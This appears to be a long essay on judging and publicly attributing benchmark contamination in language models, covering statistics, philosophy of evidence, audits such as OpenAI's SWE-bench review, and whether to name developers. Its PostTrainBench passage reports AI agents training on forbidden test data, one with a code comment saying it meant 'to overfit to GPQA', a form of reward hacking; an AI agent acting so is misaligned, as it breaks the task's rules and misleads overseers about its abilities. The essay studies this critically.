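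Repeating one test can also mislead if the tester picks the best run. In dataset inference, one lucky division of the texts into a tuning half and a testing half could produce a low p-value. Maini and colleagues therefore repeat the procedure with ten random divisions and combine the results:

combined p = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − p₁₀)

The combined p-value is never lower than the highest of the ten. If every division gives 0.02, for example, the combined value is about 0.18 and the test doesn't flag the model. This strict rule stops a tester from relying on one lucky division, but it doesn't correct for trying several benchmarks or models.

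Readers can't correct for tests they don't know about. Suppose a fifth of models are contaminated with exactly one of ten benchmarks and the rest with none, and a tester uses the detector from the first example on all ten. The detector will flag at least one benchmark for 75% of the contaminated models, but also for 40% of the clean ones. Getting at least one flag therefore has a likelihood ratio of only about 1.9, and raises the probability of contamination from 20% to 32%. If the tester publishes only the flagged benchmark, readers will take the ratio to be 12 and the probability to be 75%, even if everything the tester says is true. The same thing happens when ten teams each test one benchmark and only the team with a positive result publishes.

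An accuser should report every model, benchmark, detector, threshold and prompt format they tried, including those they abandoned early. Abandoned attempts are easy to forget because they feel like preparation rather than tests.

Correcting for the number of tests only reduces false positives that arise by chance. It doesn't help if the detector responds to a difference in wording between two sets of questions, because it will give the same wrong answer however strict the threshold. A 5% threshold also doesn't guarantee a 5% error rate. Shihab and colleagues checked their test on models without contamination, covering four kinds of exposure in five training runs each. In five of these 20 cases, the false-positive rate exceeded 7%, the limit they had set in advance.

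### How sure an accuser should be

Whether a given probability is high enough depends on the costs of the two possible errors. Let p be the probability that the accusation is true, F the cost of a false accusation and M the cost of failing to make a true one. Staying silent has an expected cost of p × M, and accusing has an expected cost of (1 − p) × F. Accusing is the better choice only when

p > F / (F + M)

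If making a false accusation is nine times as bad as failing to make a true one, the accuser should be more than 90% sure before naming the developer. The ratio of nine is only an illustration, and the accuser has to estimate how bad each error would be in the particular case.

A probability of 90% means odds of 9 to 1. To reach that from a prior of 20%, or odds of 1 to 4, the accuser needs evidence with a likelihood ratio of 36. The detector in the first example has a ratio of 12, so it gives a probability of 90% only if the prior is already about 43%.

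To reach a likelihood ratio of 36 while still catching 60% of contaminated models, the detector would have to wrongly flag no more than 1.7% of clean ones. To be 95% confident that the rate is that low, the accuser would have to test the whole procedure on about 180 clean models without a single false accusation, and hardly anyone has that many models known to be clean. Such testing can therefore seldom justify an accusation at this threshold. The accuser needs evidence whose error rate is clear from how it arises, such as a random canary, or a recited passage so long and odd that the model could not have guessed it.

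Even when the calculated chance of a coincidental match is one in a million, the likelihood ratio is far below a million, because people also make mistakes such as testing the wrong version of a model or leaving the answer in the prompt. If such mistakes produce a false flag for one clean model in a hundred, the ratio can't exceed 100, however unlikely a coincidence is. Having a second person repeat the test from scratch may strengthen the accusation more than a smaller p-value would.

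Combining detectors helps if they fail for different reasons. If two independent flags each have a likelihood ratio of 12, their joint ratio is 144, which would raise a 20% prior to 97%. Two membership tests that both rely on token probabilities are not independent, so the second may add almost nothing.

The threshold also depends on the action. If asking a developer a needless question in private is half as bad as failing to ask a necessary one, the threshold for asking is 33%. A 75% probability is then more than enough to justify a private letter, but it is below the 90% needed for a public accusation. A more serious charge raises F and therefore the threshold, so a result that justifies reporting that a model was exposed to test data may not justify alleging that someone cheated.

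### Whether the costs belong in the science

Some researchers will be uncomfortable with a standard of evidence that depends on how much harm a mistake would do. Richard Rudner defended such standards in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953), with what philosophers now call the argument from inductive risk. He argued that evidence never completely verifies a hypothesis, so scientists have to decide when it is strong enough to accept one, and that this should depend on how bad a mistake would be. For example, we would demand more evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of a poison than that a batch of belt buckles is sound.

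The usual 5% threshold doesn't avoid the problem. Rudner quotes a statistics textbook of the time, which says that there is "nothing sacred" about the common significance levels and that they rest on custom. A contamination researcher who adopts 5% accepts a particular risk of wrongly flagging a clean model, even if they have never thought about what that would do to its developer. The philosopher Heather Douglas later developed the argument, saying that scientists should weigh the social and ethical consequences of error and set the burden of proof to match.

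Richard Jeffrey objected that scientists don't need to accept or reject hypotheses, because they can report how probable a hypothesis is and leave others to act on it. Isaac Levi distinguished deciding what to believe from deciding what to do, and held that only the second requires judgments about harm. On either view, a contamination researcher should publish a likelihood ratio and let buyers, journalists and developers decide how to act on it.

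Rudner had anticipated the first objection. He replied that reporting a probability of 75% means accepting the hypothesis that it is 75%, so the same problem returns. This reply isn't very convincing, because a researcher can have a degree of confidence without first accepting a hypothesis about it. *The Scientist qua Policy Advisor Makes Value Judgments* (2022) grants that critics were right about Rudner's original argument, but defends his conclusion for scientists who advise policymakers, with a looser assumption about the form their reports must take. These scientists must still choose whether to describe 75% as "probably contaminated" or "some evidence of contamination", and no calculation can make that choice for them, though it affects what readers do.

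Jeffrey's advice works well for a survey, or for a technical paper whose readers can supply their own priors. It doesn't settle whether to publish an accusation, because naming a company is an act, and Jeffrey and Levi agree that the consequences of error matter in deciding how to act. Many readers will also see only the headline, which won't include the likelihood ratio.

The objection is right to the extent that the consequences of a mistake should affect only the threshold, not the estimate of how likely the accusation is to be true. An accuser may be tempted to assume a high prior because they think contamination is a scandal, or a low one because they fear a lawsuit. Rudner himself thought that objectivity requires scientists to be precise about their value judgments. An accuser can do that by stating the estimate and the threshold separately, so that a critic can dispute one without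 disputing the other.

### Whether a high probability is enough for blame

A rule based only on probability can awkwardly permit accusing a developer mainly because contamination is common among similar developers. Suppose that 95 of 100 small developers, all training on similar web data, have contaminated models. Someone who accuses whenever the probability exceeds 90% could accuse any of them without testing its model, and could even accuse all 100 while knowing that five are innocent.

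Cohen (1977), in *The Probable and the Provable*, described a similar case at a rodeo. There are 1,000 people in the seats, only 499 of whom paid, and nobody issued tickets. The probability that any one spectator got in without paying is 0.501, which ought to satisfy a civil court if the standard is "more likely than not". But the organisers could then sue every spectator and collect 1,000 admission fees, including 499 from people who had already paid. Cohen concluded that courts must mean something other than mathematical probability.

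A probability of 0.501 is too low, but the kind of evidence also matters. Buchak, in *Belief, Credence, and Norms*, compares two road accidents. In the first, a blue bus hits a car, and one company runs 80% of the city's blue buses. In the second, two companies run equal numbers of green buses, and an eyewitness who is right 75% of the time identifies one company's bus by its shape. Most courts would reject the claim in the first case, and the claim in the second would probably succeed, even though the company in the first case is more likely to be at fault.

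According to Thomson, the eyewitness's report counts as evidence because it has the right causal connection to the accident. If the bus did belong to that company, this would explain why the witness thought so. The company's market share doesn't explain which bus hit the car, so a court that relied on it would be right only by luck. Evidence can also be a cause of the accident instead of an effect, as it would be if the company had thrown a drunken party for its drivers that evening.

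In *Statistical Evidence, Sensitivity, and the Legal Value of Knowledge*, Enoch, Spectre and Fisher (2012) offer a different test, which they call sensitivity. They ask whether the court would still have reached its verdict if the verdict had been false. If another company's bus had caused the accident, the eyewitness would probably not have named this company, but this company's market share would have been the same.

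They don't think that this alone should matter to the law. They argue that it would be a kind of fetishism about knowledge to prefer that your children live under a legal system that convicts only on sensitive evidence rather than one that convicts fewer innocent people. Their practical reason for distrusting statistical evidence is that it ruins incentives. If a court will convict a spectator because nearly everyone else climbed the fence, the spectator gains nothing by buying a ticket.

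Buchak argues that a high probability of guilt is not enough by itself to justify blame, because blame requires believing that the person did it, and a high degree of confidence is not the same as a belief. Suppose someone stole your phone while only Jake and Barbara were in the room, and you know that men are ten times as likely as women to steal phones. If you had to bet, you should bet on Jake, but you would have no right to blame him. Buchak considers a rule much like p > F / (F + M), in which the extra unfairness of blaming someone on statistics alone makes an error worse. She rejects it because a high enough probability would still justify blame under that rule, whereas even a 99.9% rate of theft in Jake's group would not justify blaming him.

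There are also serious arguments for letting statistical evidence support a verdict on its own, and *Statistical Evidence* (2022), a law review article, defends that position. Throwing away accurate evidence leads to more mistakes, which also hurt people, and eyewitness testimony is itself right only some percentage of the time. Courts have not been entirely consistent. In 1980 a Michigan court held the rental company Hertz liable for damage by a yellow truck with its logo, on evidence that Hertz owned 90% of such trucks.

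Philosophers also disagree about what is wrong with statistical evidence. Blome-Tillmann offers counterexamples to both the causal and sensitivity accounts in *Sensitivity, Causality, and Statistical Evidence in Courts of Law*. In *Statistical Resentment*, Enoch and Spectre concede that they have no single explanation of why it seems absurd to resent a colleague for gossiping about you just because nearly everyone in the office gossips. They think people may have to settle for a messy explanation.

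An accuser doesn't have to wait for philosophers to agree, because the accounts give much the same answer about developers. A company whose model nobody has tested is in the position of the rodeo spectator. The contamination rate among similar companies would be the same if this one had filtered its data perfectly, and it does not explain anything this company did. The incentive argument is also strong here. If critics accuse developers according to the industry's record, a developer that pays for careful filtering gets no protection from it. (Enoch and colleagues do warn that incentives work in more complicated ways for organisations than for a single gatecrasher.)

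A detector result is different, even when it comes as a p-value. Thomson points out that numerical evidence can have the right causal connection, as a company's hiring statistics can in a discrimination case. If a model ranks a canary first among a million strings, training on the canary would explain the ranking, which would almost certainly not have happened otherwise. But a detector that flags a benchmark because its questions differ in style from the comparison set would have flagged it even if the developer had not trained on it, so its result is no better than a guess about whether that developer did.

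The evidence may also support one part of an accusation but not another. In another of Thomson's cases, a woman sees that a cab ran her off the road but can't see its colour. Her testimony is individual evidence that a cab did it, but only the number of red cabs in town suggests that it was a red one. Similarly, a model reciting a benchmark is individual evidence that it was exposed to the benchmark. If the accuser adds that the exposure was deliberate because most exposures on that scale are, the part of the accusation that assigns blame is only a statistical guess.

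Base rates are still good evidence for other purposes. Enoch and Spectre see nothing wrong with choosing an Asian car because Asian cars tend to be fuel-efficient, and a buyer can likewise distrust every score on an old public benchmark without knowing anything about a given developer. The buyer is judging a product or making a bet, not blaming anyone. Enoch and Spectre also find it absurd to praise an individual for courage on group statistics alone. It would be just as baseless to praise an untested developer for clean data because most of its competitors have clean data.

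The base rate belongs in Bayes' rule, but it shouldn't decide whether an accusation meets the threshold. Suppose a weak detector has a likelihood ratio of 3 and flags a developer's model. If 80% of models in the developer's group are contaminated, the probability that this one is contaminated is 92%. If only 20% are, the probability is 43%. With a 90% threshold, the accuser could name the first developer but not the second, only because of what other companies had done.

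One way to prevent this is to cap the prior at 50% and leave lower priors unchanged. With a threshold of 90%, the evidence about the model itself must then have a likelihood ratio of at least 9, however bad the developer's competitors are. The cap will sometimes protect a developer that did train on the test, which is the loss of accuracy that Enoch and colleagues warn about. That loss seems acceptable for public accusations, because an accuser can usually run another test before publishing, and a buyer who only wants to avoid a bad model can ignore the cap.

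## Ruling out other explanations and finding where the test data came from

A responsibility claim depends on how the test items got into the training data and who could have kept them out. Finding that out takes five checks, roughly in order of cost:

1. Was the text so predictable or so widely quoted that a model could produce it without training on the test item?
2. Was the item online before the benchmark existed?
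3. Did a base model, a teacher model or a shared dataset bring it in?
4. Did the benchmark's publisher label the test data as something else?
5. Could the developer have filtered it out with the tools of the time?

An outsider can often do the first two with a search engine. The other three usually need documents or answers from the developer, and an accuser who can't get them should claim only exposure.

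### Text a model can complete without having trained on it

Recitation tests rely on the assumption that a model can only recite a long passage if that passage was in its training data. Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*. They trained models on 33.6 billion tokens of web text and collected the 50-token passages that each model could finish exactly when given the first 25 tokens. The model with 1.6 billion parameters could finish 151,598 of these passages. They then deleted every exact copy of those passages from the training data, trained a new model from scratch on the remaining text, and found that it could still finish about 40% of them.

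Most of the explanation is that the filter missed near-copies. The team searched the data for a random few of the surviving passages and found slightly different versions of every one. A much stricter filter, which deleted any stretch of text sharing five consecutive tokens with a passage, brought the share down to about 1%. More of what remained was simple patterns, such as counting in Roman numerals. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) repeated the experiment with another model, OLMo-2-1B, and found that many of the memorised passages were software licences and other boilerplate.

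If the model may have seen only a close variant of a test item, a claim of exposure still mostly holds, because close variants count as contamination, but a claim that the developer trained on the benchmark's own file does not. The accuser should therefore write that the model trained on "this text or a close variant of it", and should accept that a developer who searched for the exact question and found nothing may be telling the truth.

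An unsuccessful search doesn't clear the developer either. Liu and colleagues also fine-tuned models on up to 2,000 scrambled copies of a text the models had never seen. Even when about half the tokens were replaced with random ones, a model with half a billion parameters could reproduce the original. They warn that a dishonest developer could contaminate a model this way and still pass an overlap check.

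The accuser should search the web for the passage the model recited, leaving out the benchmark's name, and count the unrelated pages that contain it. For code, they should also ignore anything that any competent programmer would have written, such as an obvious variable name or the standard fix for a common bug.

### Items that are older than their benchmark

Even a new test can contain old questions. *MathArena* (2025), a project that tests models on recent mathematics competitions, checked two contests from 2025 and found similar versions online for eight of the 30 AIME problems and one of the 30 from HMMT, another American competition. The matched problems were mostly easier ones and didn't affect the overall results. But a model could have trained on any of the online versions before the contests, and its developer couldn't have filtered them out as test questions because the tests didn't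 exist yet.

Programmers had published the fix for every SWE-bench task before the benchmark existed. A model trained on the 12 projects that the tasks come from has therefore probably been exposed to the answers, even if its developer never used a SWE-bench file.

To show that the model trained on the benchmark itself, the accuser needs a detail that appears only in the benchmark's copy of the problems. ERNIE's output had such a detail because it reproduced the HumanEval problems in the benchmark's order. A random canary string would also work.

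### OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified

OpenAI's February 2026 audit, which started with the company's own models, ran into this difficulty. OpenAI had engineers review 138 tasks that its earlier model o3 could not solve consistently in 64 attempts, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of them. The hidden tests often required details missing from the task description. When GPT-5.2 solved 31 "almost impossible" tasks, the company therefore suspected that the model had been trained on the fixes.

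OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models: GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview. For each task, GPT-5 received the identifier, the description, the official fix and the hidden tests. It had up to 15 turns to get task-specific details out of each model, and could change the model's standing instructions, the question and the opening words of the model's reply. After each turn, a judge model rated how much new information the reply revealed and graded the contamination from "none" to "strong". GPT-5 then adapted its next attempt.

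Because GPT-5 had access to the answers, a second judge checked for leaks in every case graded "strong", and people reviewed the examples OpenAI published. The company left out reasoning models and acknowledged that the three models it tested probably differ in ability.

OpenAI published one transcript for each model, and they are not equally convincing.

Gemini 3 Flash received only a task identifier, `django__django-11099`, and a request for the task's exact text. It correctly identified the bug, which was that Django, a web framework, accepted usernames ending in a line break. It also gave the corrected pattern, the right file and the right line numbers. Guessing is very unlikely to explain this. But the identifier contains the number of the public GitHub pull request that fixed the bug, so Gemini could have learned these details from Django's own history rather than from the benchmark.

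GPT-5.2 received an identifier and part of the description, which said that Django "shouldn't make a database query when username is None". It named the right file and function and wrote two lines that stop the login if the username or password is missing. These lines match the official fix, but GPT-5.2 put them in the wrong place, before Django has looked for the username under other field names. Its version could therefore lock out people who log in with an email address, although OpenAI describes it as the exact official fix. GPT-5.2 also labeled its answer approximate. A good programmer with the same hint might have written something similar, although the hint doesn't mention the password.

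Claude Opus 4.5 was asked about a fix to Astropy, an astronomy library, that stopped an automatic data conversion. It named the file and function and correctly quoted a comment and the four lines of code below it. The official fix deletes those lines, so Claude had recited the old code, which was public before anyone fixed the bug and which SWE-bench gives to every model as the starting point. The transcript is good evidence that Claude trained on Astropy's source code, but it doesn't show that Claude had seen the solution, because the question had already revealed what the fix did.

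OpenAI's conclusion that all three models had seen at least some of the problems and solutions is probably right. The problems come from popular public projects, and it would be strange if a leading coding model had never trained on their history. But much of the confidence in that conclusion comes from how likely it already was before anyone tested the models, and the Claude transcript on its own would not support a public claim about Anthropic.

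The audit also lacks the controls that such a claim would need. Testing three models on 500 tasks, with up to 15 turns each, could have produced up to 22,500 replies, but OpenAI published only three and didn't say how many it had graded "strong". It also reported no results for known negatives. For these, it could have used bugs that the same projects fixed after the models were trained, where any "strong" grade would have to come from a leak or a lucky guess. The closest thing to a control was SWE-bench Pro, a newer benchmark, where the procedure found fewer and milder cases and no model produced a complete official fix. This suggests that the judges don't grade everything as contaminated, but OpenAI gave no counts for that benchmark either.

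There is even less evidence for inflation. OpenAI wrote that models which had seen the problems were more likely to succeed, and that rising scores increasingly reflected exposure, but it published no measurement of the effect. Press (2026), one of SWE-bench's creators, rejects the argument that public source material makes such benchmarks invalid, and points out that scores were near zero at first. That is a fair reply to the assumption that exposure automatically raises scores, but it doesn't settle much about today's models, because larger models memorise more. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, the largest model could recite more than twice as many passages as the smallest.

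Solving an "almost impossible" task is also weaker evidence of contamination than it sounds. In a later audit, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated review classed 27.4% of SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks as broken, and human engineers put the share at 34.1%. The best models were passing 80.3% of the tasks, so they must have passed some of the broken ones. Lax tests can explain some of those passes. In other cases, the models may have already known the fix, or the reviewers may have underestimated what a model could work out from the surrounding code.

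Despite these weaknesses, OpenAI's evidence was enough to support its conclusion, because the conclusion was about the benchmark and not about any developer. Even if the Claude transcript proves nothing about the fix, the advice to stop reporting SWE-bench Verified scores is still sound, and OpenAI hasn't accused Anthropic of anything. An accusation would have been harder to trust because Anthropic and Google are OpenAI's rivals. Conclusions about benchmarks are also easier to retract. OpenAI had recommended SWE-bench Pro as the replacement, and it withdrew that recommendation after the second audit.

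### Base models, teachers and shared datasets

If a company built its product on someone else's public model, the accuser should run the same detector on that base model. If the base model reproduces the test items, it is the most likely source of the contamination. If only the finished product reproduces them, the exposure probably came later. The comparison is less reliable when the product reproduces none of them, because fine-tuning can stop a model from reproducing test items without removing the inflated score. This may have happened with the model that DeepSeek built on Qwen2.5-Math-7B.

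Qwen2.5 shows how contamination in one model can affect other groups' research. Wu and colleagues point out that some of the GitHub repositories Alibaba trained on store benchmark problems beside their official solutions. Other research groups then used Qwen2.5 to test new training methods and reported large gains on MATH-500. Those results could be unreliable even if the groups added no test questions themselves. Training on clean data doesn't necessarily help, because Kocyigit and Yildirim found that it can bring back a contamination effect that had faded. Wu and colleagues advised researchers to use uncontaminated benchmarks and several families of models, which seems the right tone to take with people who inherited a problem.

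Teacher models are harder to trace. The evidence that lists of numbers can pass GPQA knowledge from teacher to student was weak, but Mansurov and colleagues got a clearer result with ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions. Their smallest student's accuracy rose from 50.0% to 56.3% after training on numbers from a teacher trained on ARC, but fell to 47.4% with numbers from a teacher without that training. The teacher had used only ARC's training split, so this was not contamination, and students from another model family gained almost nothing. Still, searching a student's training data can't reveal knowledge passed on this way, so the accuser should ask which teacher the developer used and what the teacher's makers know about its training data.

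Shared datasets bring in test items as well. *PostTrainBench* (2026) tests AI agents by having them fine-tune small models for ten hours, with a rule against using test data. The researchers had a language model read the agents' code and training scripts, and it raised 23 contamination flags. Three cases show why the route matters:

- Claude Opus 4.6 used a public collection of coding exercises that contained problems derived from HumanEval.
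- GPT-5.1 Codex Max repeatedly trained on the test data of BFCL, a benchmark for using software tools, which the site Hugging Face hosts under the label "train".
- MiniMax M2.5 loaded 448 GPQA questions and repeated them ten times, with a comment in its code saying that the purpose was "to overfit to GPQA".

A detector run on the finished models would show exposure in all three cases. Only the scripts show that one agent picked up a contaminated dataset, another probably trusted a bad label, and the third trained on the test on purpose. Even with the scripts, *PostTrainBench* classifies the BFCL case as "reward hacking" (gaming the measure), although it explains that the agent often failed to recognise what the "train" subset contained. The Soofi S consortium made the same mistake with GPQA, which few people would call hacking.

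Anyone who finds exposure to BFCL or GPQA should check how the host site labels the data, ideally in the version that was online when the developer downloaded it. The publisher of a mislabelled benchmark shares the responsibility, and only the publisher can fix the problem for everyone.

Developers increasingly leave data preparation to AI agents, so some future contamination will come from an agent whose logs nobody read. The company is still responsible for checking the agent's work, but it would be false to say the company contaminated its training data on purpose unless someone there knew.

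### Surprising scores and the case of GLM-5.2

Sometimes nobody has run a detector, and people suspect contamination only because a score seems too good. GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, did remarkably well on PostTrainBench for a model that anyone can download. The Decoder reported that it beat OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, and *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost* lists it as the leader, with its training data and methods undisclosed. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *GLM-5.2 Is The New Best Open Model*, noticed that it did worse on tests that are harder to target, and judged it "somewhat benchmaxxed, but not excessively". That is a reasonable way to report an impression, and it describes tuning towards benchmarks in general rather than training on test items.

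A suspicion of cheating on PostTrainBench could mean two things. GLM-5.2 might have trained its small models on test questions, as other agents did. The logs of its runs record which data it loaded. If they show only permitted data, that settles the suspicion about those runs without relying on Zhipu's word. Alternatively, Zhipu might have trained GLM-5.2 to be good at this kind of task. The logs can't show whether it did, and this would be contamination only if the training data included material from the benchmark itself. So a critic should read the logs before posting, and a defender who cites clean logs should claim only that the runs were clean.

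A surprisingly high score is stronger evidence of contamination when the comparison controls for difficulty. *MathArena* used human contestants' results to work out what score on AIME 2024 would match a model's score on AIME 2025. Most models scored 10 to 20 points higher on the older contest than this predicted, and QwQ-Preview-32B scored nearly 60 points higher. Contamination is a good candidate explanation for a gap that large, but the gap doesn't show where the problems came from.

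Formatting can also change scores substantially. Wu and colleagues found that Qwen2.5's base models scored much lower on MATH-500 when the questions came in the official chat format. Much of the apparent gain from later training came from the model adapting to that format.

### When negligence is a fair word

Calling a developer negligent means claiming that it failed to take a precaution a reasonable developer would have taken at the time. The accuser has to show that the risk was known, that the precaution was affordable, and that it would have prevented this particular contamination. The last condition is easy to forget, and in the Soofi S case it would have been a mistake to blame the lack of a word-matching filter because the filter would not have prevented the contamination.

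Nvidia's *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) describes the kind of contamination check a well-funded developer can now run. Nvidia compared its post-training data with 30 benchmarks. It reduced each training sample to its problem statement, then looked for benchmark questions that shared wording with it or were close in meaning. A language model judged each suspicious pair, and Nvidia removed the 20,671 samples that were severely contaminated, about 0.09% of the data. These matched 1,808 benchmark questions.

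To test the process, Nvidia planted over 10,000 altered versions of questions from two benchmarks, including paraphrases and translations, among a similar number of harmless samples. The judge detected 87.5% of those based on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work, and 79.1% of those based on GPQA Diamond. It wrongly flagged one harmless sample. Since even this process missed about a fifth of the altered GPQA questions, finding a few paraphrases in a model's training data doesn't show that its developer was careless. The check also covered only post-training data. Both Nemotron models had earlier been trained on the outputs of larger Nvidia models, and searching text would not reveal what they learned that way.

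It would be unfair to hold a model from 2024 to a standard published in October 2026. According to Liu and colleagues, OpenAI looked for shared runs of 50 characters when it checked GPT-4 for contamination, and Meta looked for runs of eight tokens for Llama 3. Alibaba used a similar 13-token filter for Qwen2.5-Math. A small university group also can't be expected to match Nvidia. But some checks take very little effort, such as searching for exact copies of a test, searching for a published canary, and reading the page that describes a dataset. OpenAI recommends that developers filter strictly for canaries. A developer that trains on files containing a well-known canary and then reports a score on that benchmark has very little excuse.

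Filtering may be the wrong thing to ask for with SWE-bench, because removing Django's history from the training data would make a coding model worse at helping people who use Django. Nvidia deliberately trained its larger model on whole repositories, their histories, and bug reports paired with their fixes, which is not improper. Any fault would lie in later quoting a SWE-bench score as if the tasks were new to the model.

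These are reasonable starting points for the common cases:

| How the test items got in | What the developer could have done | Fair description |
|---|---|---|
| Public material older than the benchmark | Warn readers about the score | Accidental exposure; careless if it knew of the overlap and gave no warning |
| A test split labelled "train" | Read the dataset's description | An honest mistake; negligent if it repeats a known one |
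| A base or teacher model | Ask the supplier; test on new questions | Inherited; at fault only for an unqualified score |
| Paraphrases in collected data | Search by meaning as well as wording | Usually not negligent before such tools were common |
| Exact copies, or files with a canary | Run a simple text search | Negligent, if it then reported the score |
| Test items it had found and left in | Remove them or withdraw the score | Worse than negligent |

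Developers have duties even when the contamination is innocent. A developer that receives a specific, credible report should search its data, publish what it finds, and withdraw the score or add a warning. It should also tell anyone who built on its model, since they can't search the data themselves. A developer that inherited the contamination from a supplier's model can ask the supplier about it, test its own product on new questions, and list the contamination status as unknown until it gets an answer.

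Once a developer has a credible report, it knows that its score may be misleading. If it does none of this and keeps advertising the score, it is negligent, even if the original exposure was nobody's fault. This is often the easiest responsibility claim for an outsider to prove, because it depends on when the developer learned of the problem and what it continued to publish, not on how the test items got in.

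## Deciding whether to name the developer

After working out which claim the evidence supports, a critic still has to decide how specific to be in public. The critic can name the developer, name only the model, publish results without names, or report only that the benchmark is compromised. The critic can also say nothing, but seldom has to choose between naming the developer and silence, because it is nearly always possible to warn about the benchmark, which does a developer much less harm.

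### Four ways to report a result

Some evidence concerns only the benchmark. In *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, Reddy M and Karmakar (2026) searched the web for 513 MMLU questions. They flagged a question if the top five results contained both the correct answer and more than 30% of the question's eight-word sequences, and 13.8% of the questions were flagged. This result would hold whichever models existed, so there is no developer to name. A buyer who can switch to another test needs only a report that MMLU questions circulate with their answers, and such a report is easy to retract.

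A warning that names no developer works badly when contamination is uneven. Suppose a buyer is choosing between two models with the same score, only one of which was trained on the test. The warning makes the buyer trust both scores less, so it hurts the clean model as much as the contaminated one.

A survey of how common contamination is, or a paper that introduces a detector, can leave developers unnamed because its readers don't need to know about any particular model. But no developer can respond to an anonymous finding, and nobody else can check it. Readers will also guess which developer is meant, and because the field has so few leading developers, a phrase like "one leading Chinese model" puts several companies under suspicion, most of them wrongly.

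Naming only the model does little to hide the developer, since Alibaba is widely known to make Qwen, but it limits the claim to what the tester observed. "Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced 273 problem endings" is a test result, while "Alibaba trained on the test" also attributes an action to the company. This difference matters most when a company inherited the contamination from another developer's base model.

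Readers can take even a neutral comparison as an accusation. *Gaperon* (2025), which presents a family of French and English models, reports deliberately training some versions on benchmark test sets to see how far the scores would rise. It plots the results beside those of other companies' models and warns in bold type that the figure does not imply deliberate contamination of those models.

How sure an accuser should be before naming a developer also depends on the other options. Suppose the threshold is 90% when the only alternative is silence. If a warning about the benchmark would prevent half the harm, only the other half counts in favour of naming, and the threshold rises to about 95%.

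### What readers gain from a name

Buyers look up scores by model, so a finding about one model helps them only if they know which one it is. Researchers need to know too, and those testing new training methods on Qwen2.5 needed to hear that MATH-500 was unreliable for that family of models. A warning about "some open models" would have given them little reason to change their experiments.

Naming the developer also lets other people check the claim. Wu and colleagues reported the exact model versions they tested and the share of each problem they showed the models. Anand could then test other models in the same family and measure how often the method gives false alarms. Nobody could have done this for an unnamed model. The accused developer also needs to know which model and which problems are in question before it can search its data.

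### Whether publicity brings repair

People who favour naming also argue that it makes companies fix problems. Some of the best-known evidence comes from facial analysis. In May 2017 an audit called Gender Shades tested commercial programs from IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company Megvii (sold as Face++) that classify a person's gender from a photograph. It used photographs of members of parliament, roughly balanced by gender and skin type. All three programs did worst on darker-skinned women. The auditors published the results, with the companies' names, in February 2018.

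*Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) repeated the test in August 2018 and added two companies, Amazon and Kairos. The table gives each program's overall error rate and the gap between the groups it classified worst and best.

| Company | Named in the 2018 report? | Overall error, May 2017 | Overall error, August 2018 | Gap, May 2017 | Gap, August 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | Yes | 12.1% | 4.4% | 34.4 points | 16.7 points |
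| Megvii (Face++) | Yes | 9.9% | 1.6% | 33.7 points | 3.6 points |
| Microsoft | Yes | 6.2% | 0.5% | 20.8 points | 1.5 points |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 6.6% | Not tested | 22.5 points |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 8.7% | Not tested | 31.4 points |

All three named companies had released new versions, and their error rates on darker-skinned women had fallen by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points. Amazon and Kairos were still making about as many errors as the named companies had a year earlier. Raji and Buolamwini attribute part of the effect to naming several companies at once. An anonymous audit puts no particular company under pressure, and an audit of a single company doesn't make it worry that its competitors will improve first.

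The improvement is real, but it's less clear how much of it came from the naming. Nobody had tested Amazon or Kairos in 2017, so they may have been improving too, and Raji and Buolamwini say the data allow no conclusion about that. They also chose the two companies deliberately, Kairos because it had publicly engaged with the original study and Amazon because police were using its product.

The auditors had also notified the named companies privately, sending them the paper in December 2017 with the company names removed. When the study came out two months later, IBM had results from an updated program ready. At least one repair was under way before the public read any names, though this hardly shows that publicity was unnecessary, since IBM knew that publication was coming.

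It is also unclear what the companies repaired. The follow-up audit used the same photographs as the first. The auditors had not shared them, but their paper contained enough information for a company to rebuild the set and tune its program to it. IBM built its own version and reported an error rate of 3.46% on darker-skinned women, counting only the cases in which its program was at least 99% confident. Raji and Buolamwini measured 16.97%. A company under public pressure has a reason to improve its test score as well as its product, so someone independent has to measure the repair.

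Getting the same result for contamination would be harder still. Gender Shades measured its finding directly, by comparing a program's answers with known labels, and a company that disagreed could run the photographs again. An outsider has to infer contamination, and a developer that did nothing wrong would have to show that the benchmark is absent from a huge body of training data that it may be unwilling to publish. Publicity puts the same pressure on that developer as on a guilty one, and might lead it to withdraw a valid score.

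Public pressure can also lead developers to hide contamination instead of fixing it. A facial analysis company can't easily pass a repeat of the same test without classifying the faces correctly, but a developer accused because its model recites test questions can train the model to stop reciting them, which may leave the inflated score in place. If the model later passes the detector, critics can't assume that the developer has fixed anything.

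Developers usually repair contamination by withdrawing the score and cleaning the training data for the next model, because nobody can simply delete a benchmark from a finished model. The few known cases give mixed evidence on whether publicity leads to such repairs. The Soofi S consortium withdrew its scores within a week of public criticism, while Alibaba does not appear to have answered the accusation about Qwen2.5. Cursor removed its codebase from the training data for future models and began revising CursorBench, announcing both in the footnote that disclosed the problem. Publicity probably helps when the developer can confirm the finding for itself, but there is too little evidence to count on it.

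### The case against naming

A mistaken accusation does more damage when it names the developer, and how much depends on who the developer is. A large company with many products can survive a mistaken report about one model, but a university group with a single model may lose its next grant and may not have the staff to search terabytes of data for a reply. This risk is reason enough not to name anyone based on a weak detector result. It is a much weaker reason to withhold a name when anyone can verify the claim in a published dataset, because the chance of error is small.

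Critics may also look hardest at developers they dislike, or at foreign ones. This can mislead readers even if every accusation is sound. Suppose that one in five Chinese models and one in five American models are contaminated, and that a detector catches 60% of contaminated models and wrongly flags 5% of clean ones. A critic who tests 20 Chinese models and five American ones will flag, on average, 3.2 Chinese models and 0.8 American ones. A flag is as likely to be right for a Chinese model as for an American one, but readers will see four times as many accusations against Chinese companies and may conclude that they cheat more.

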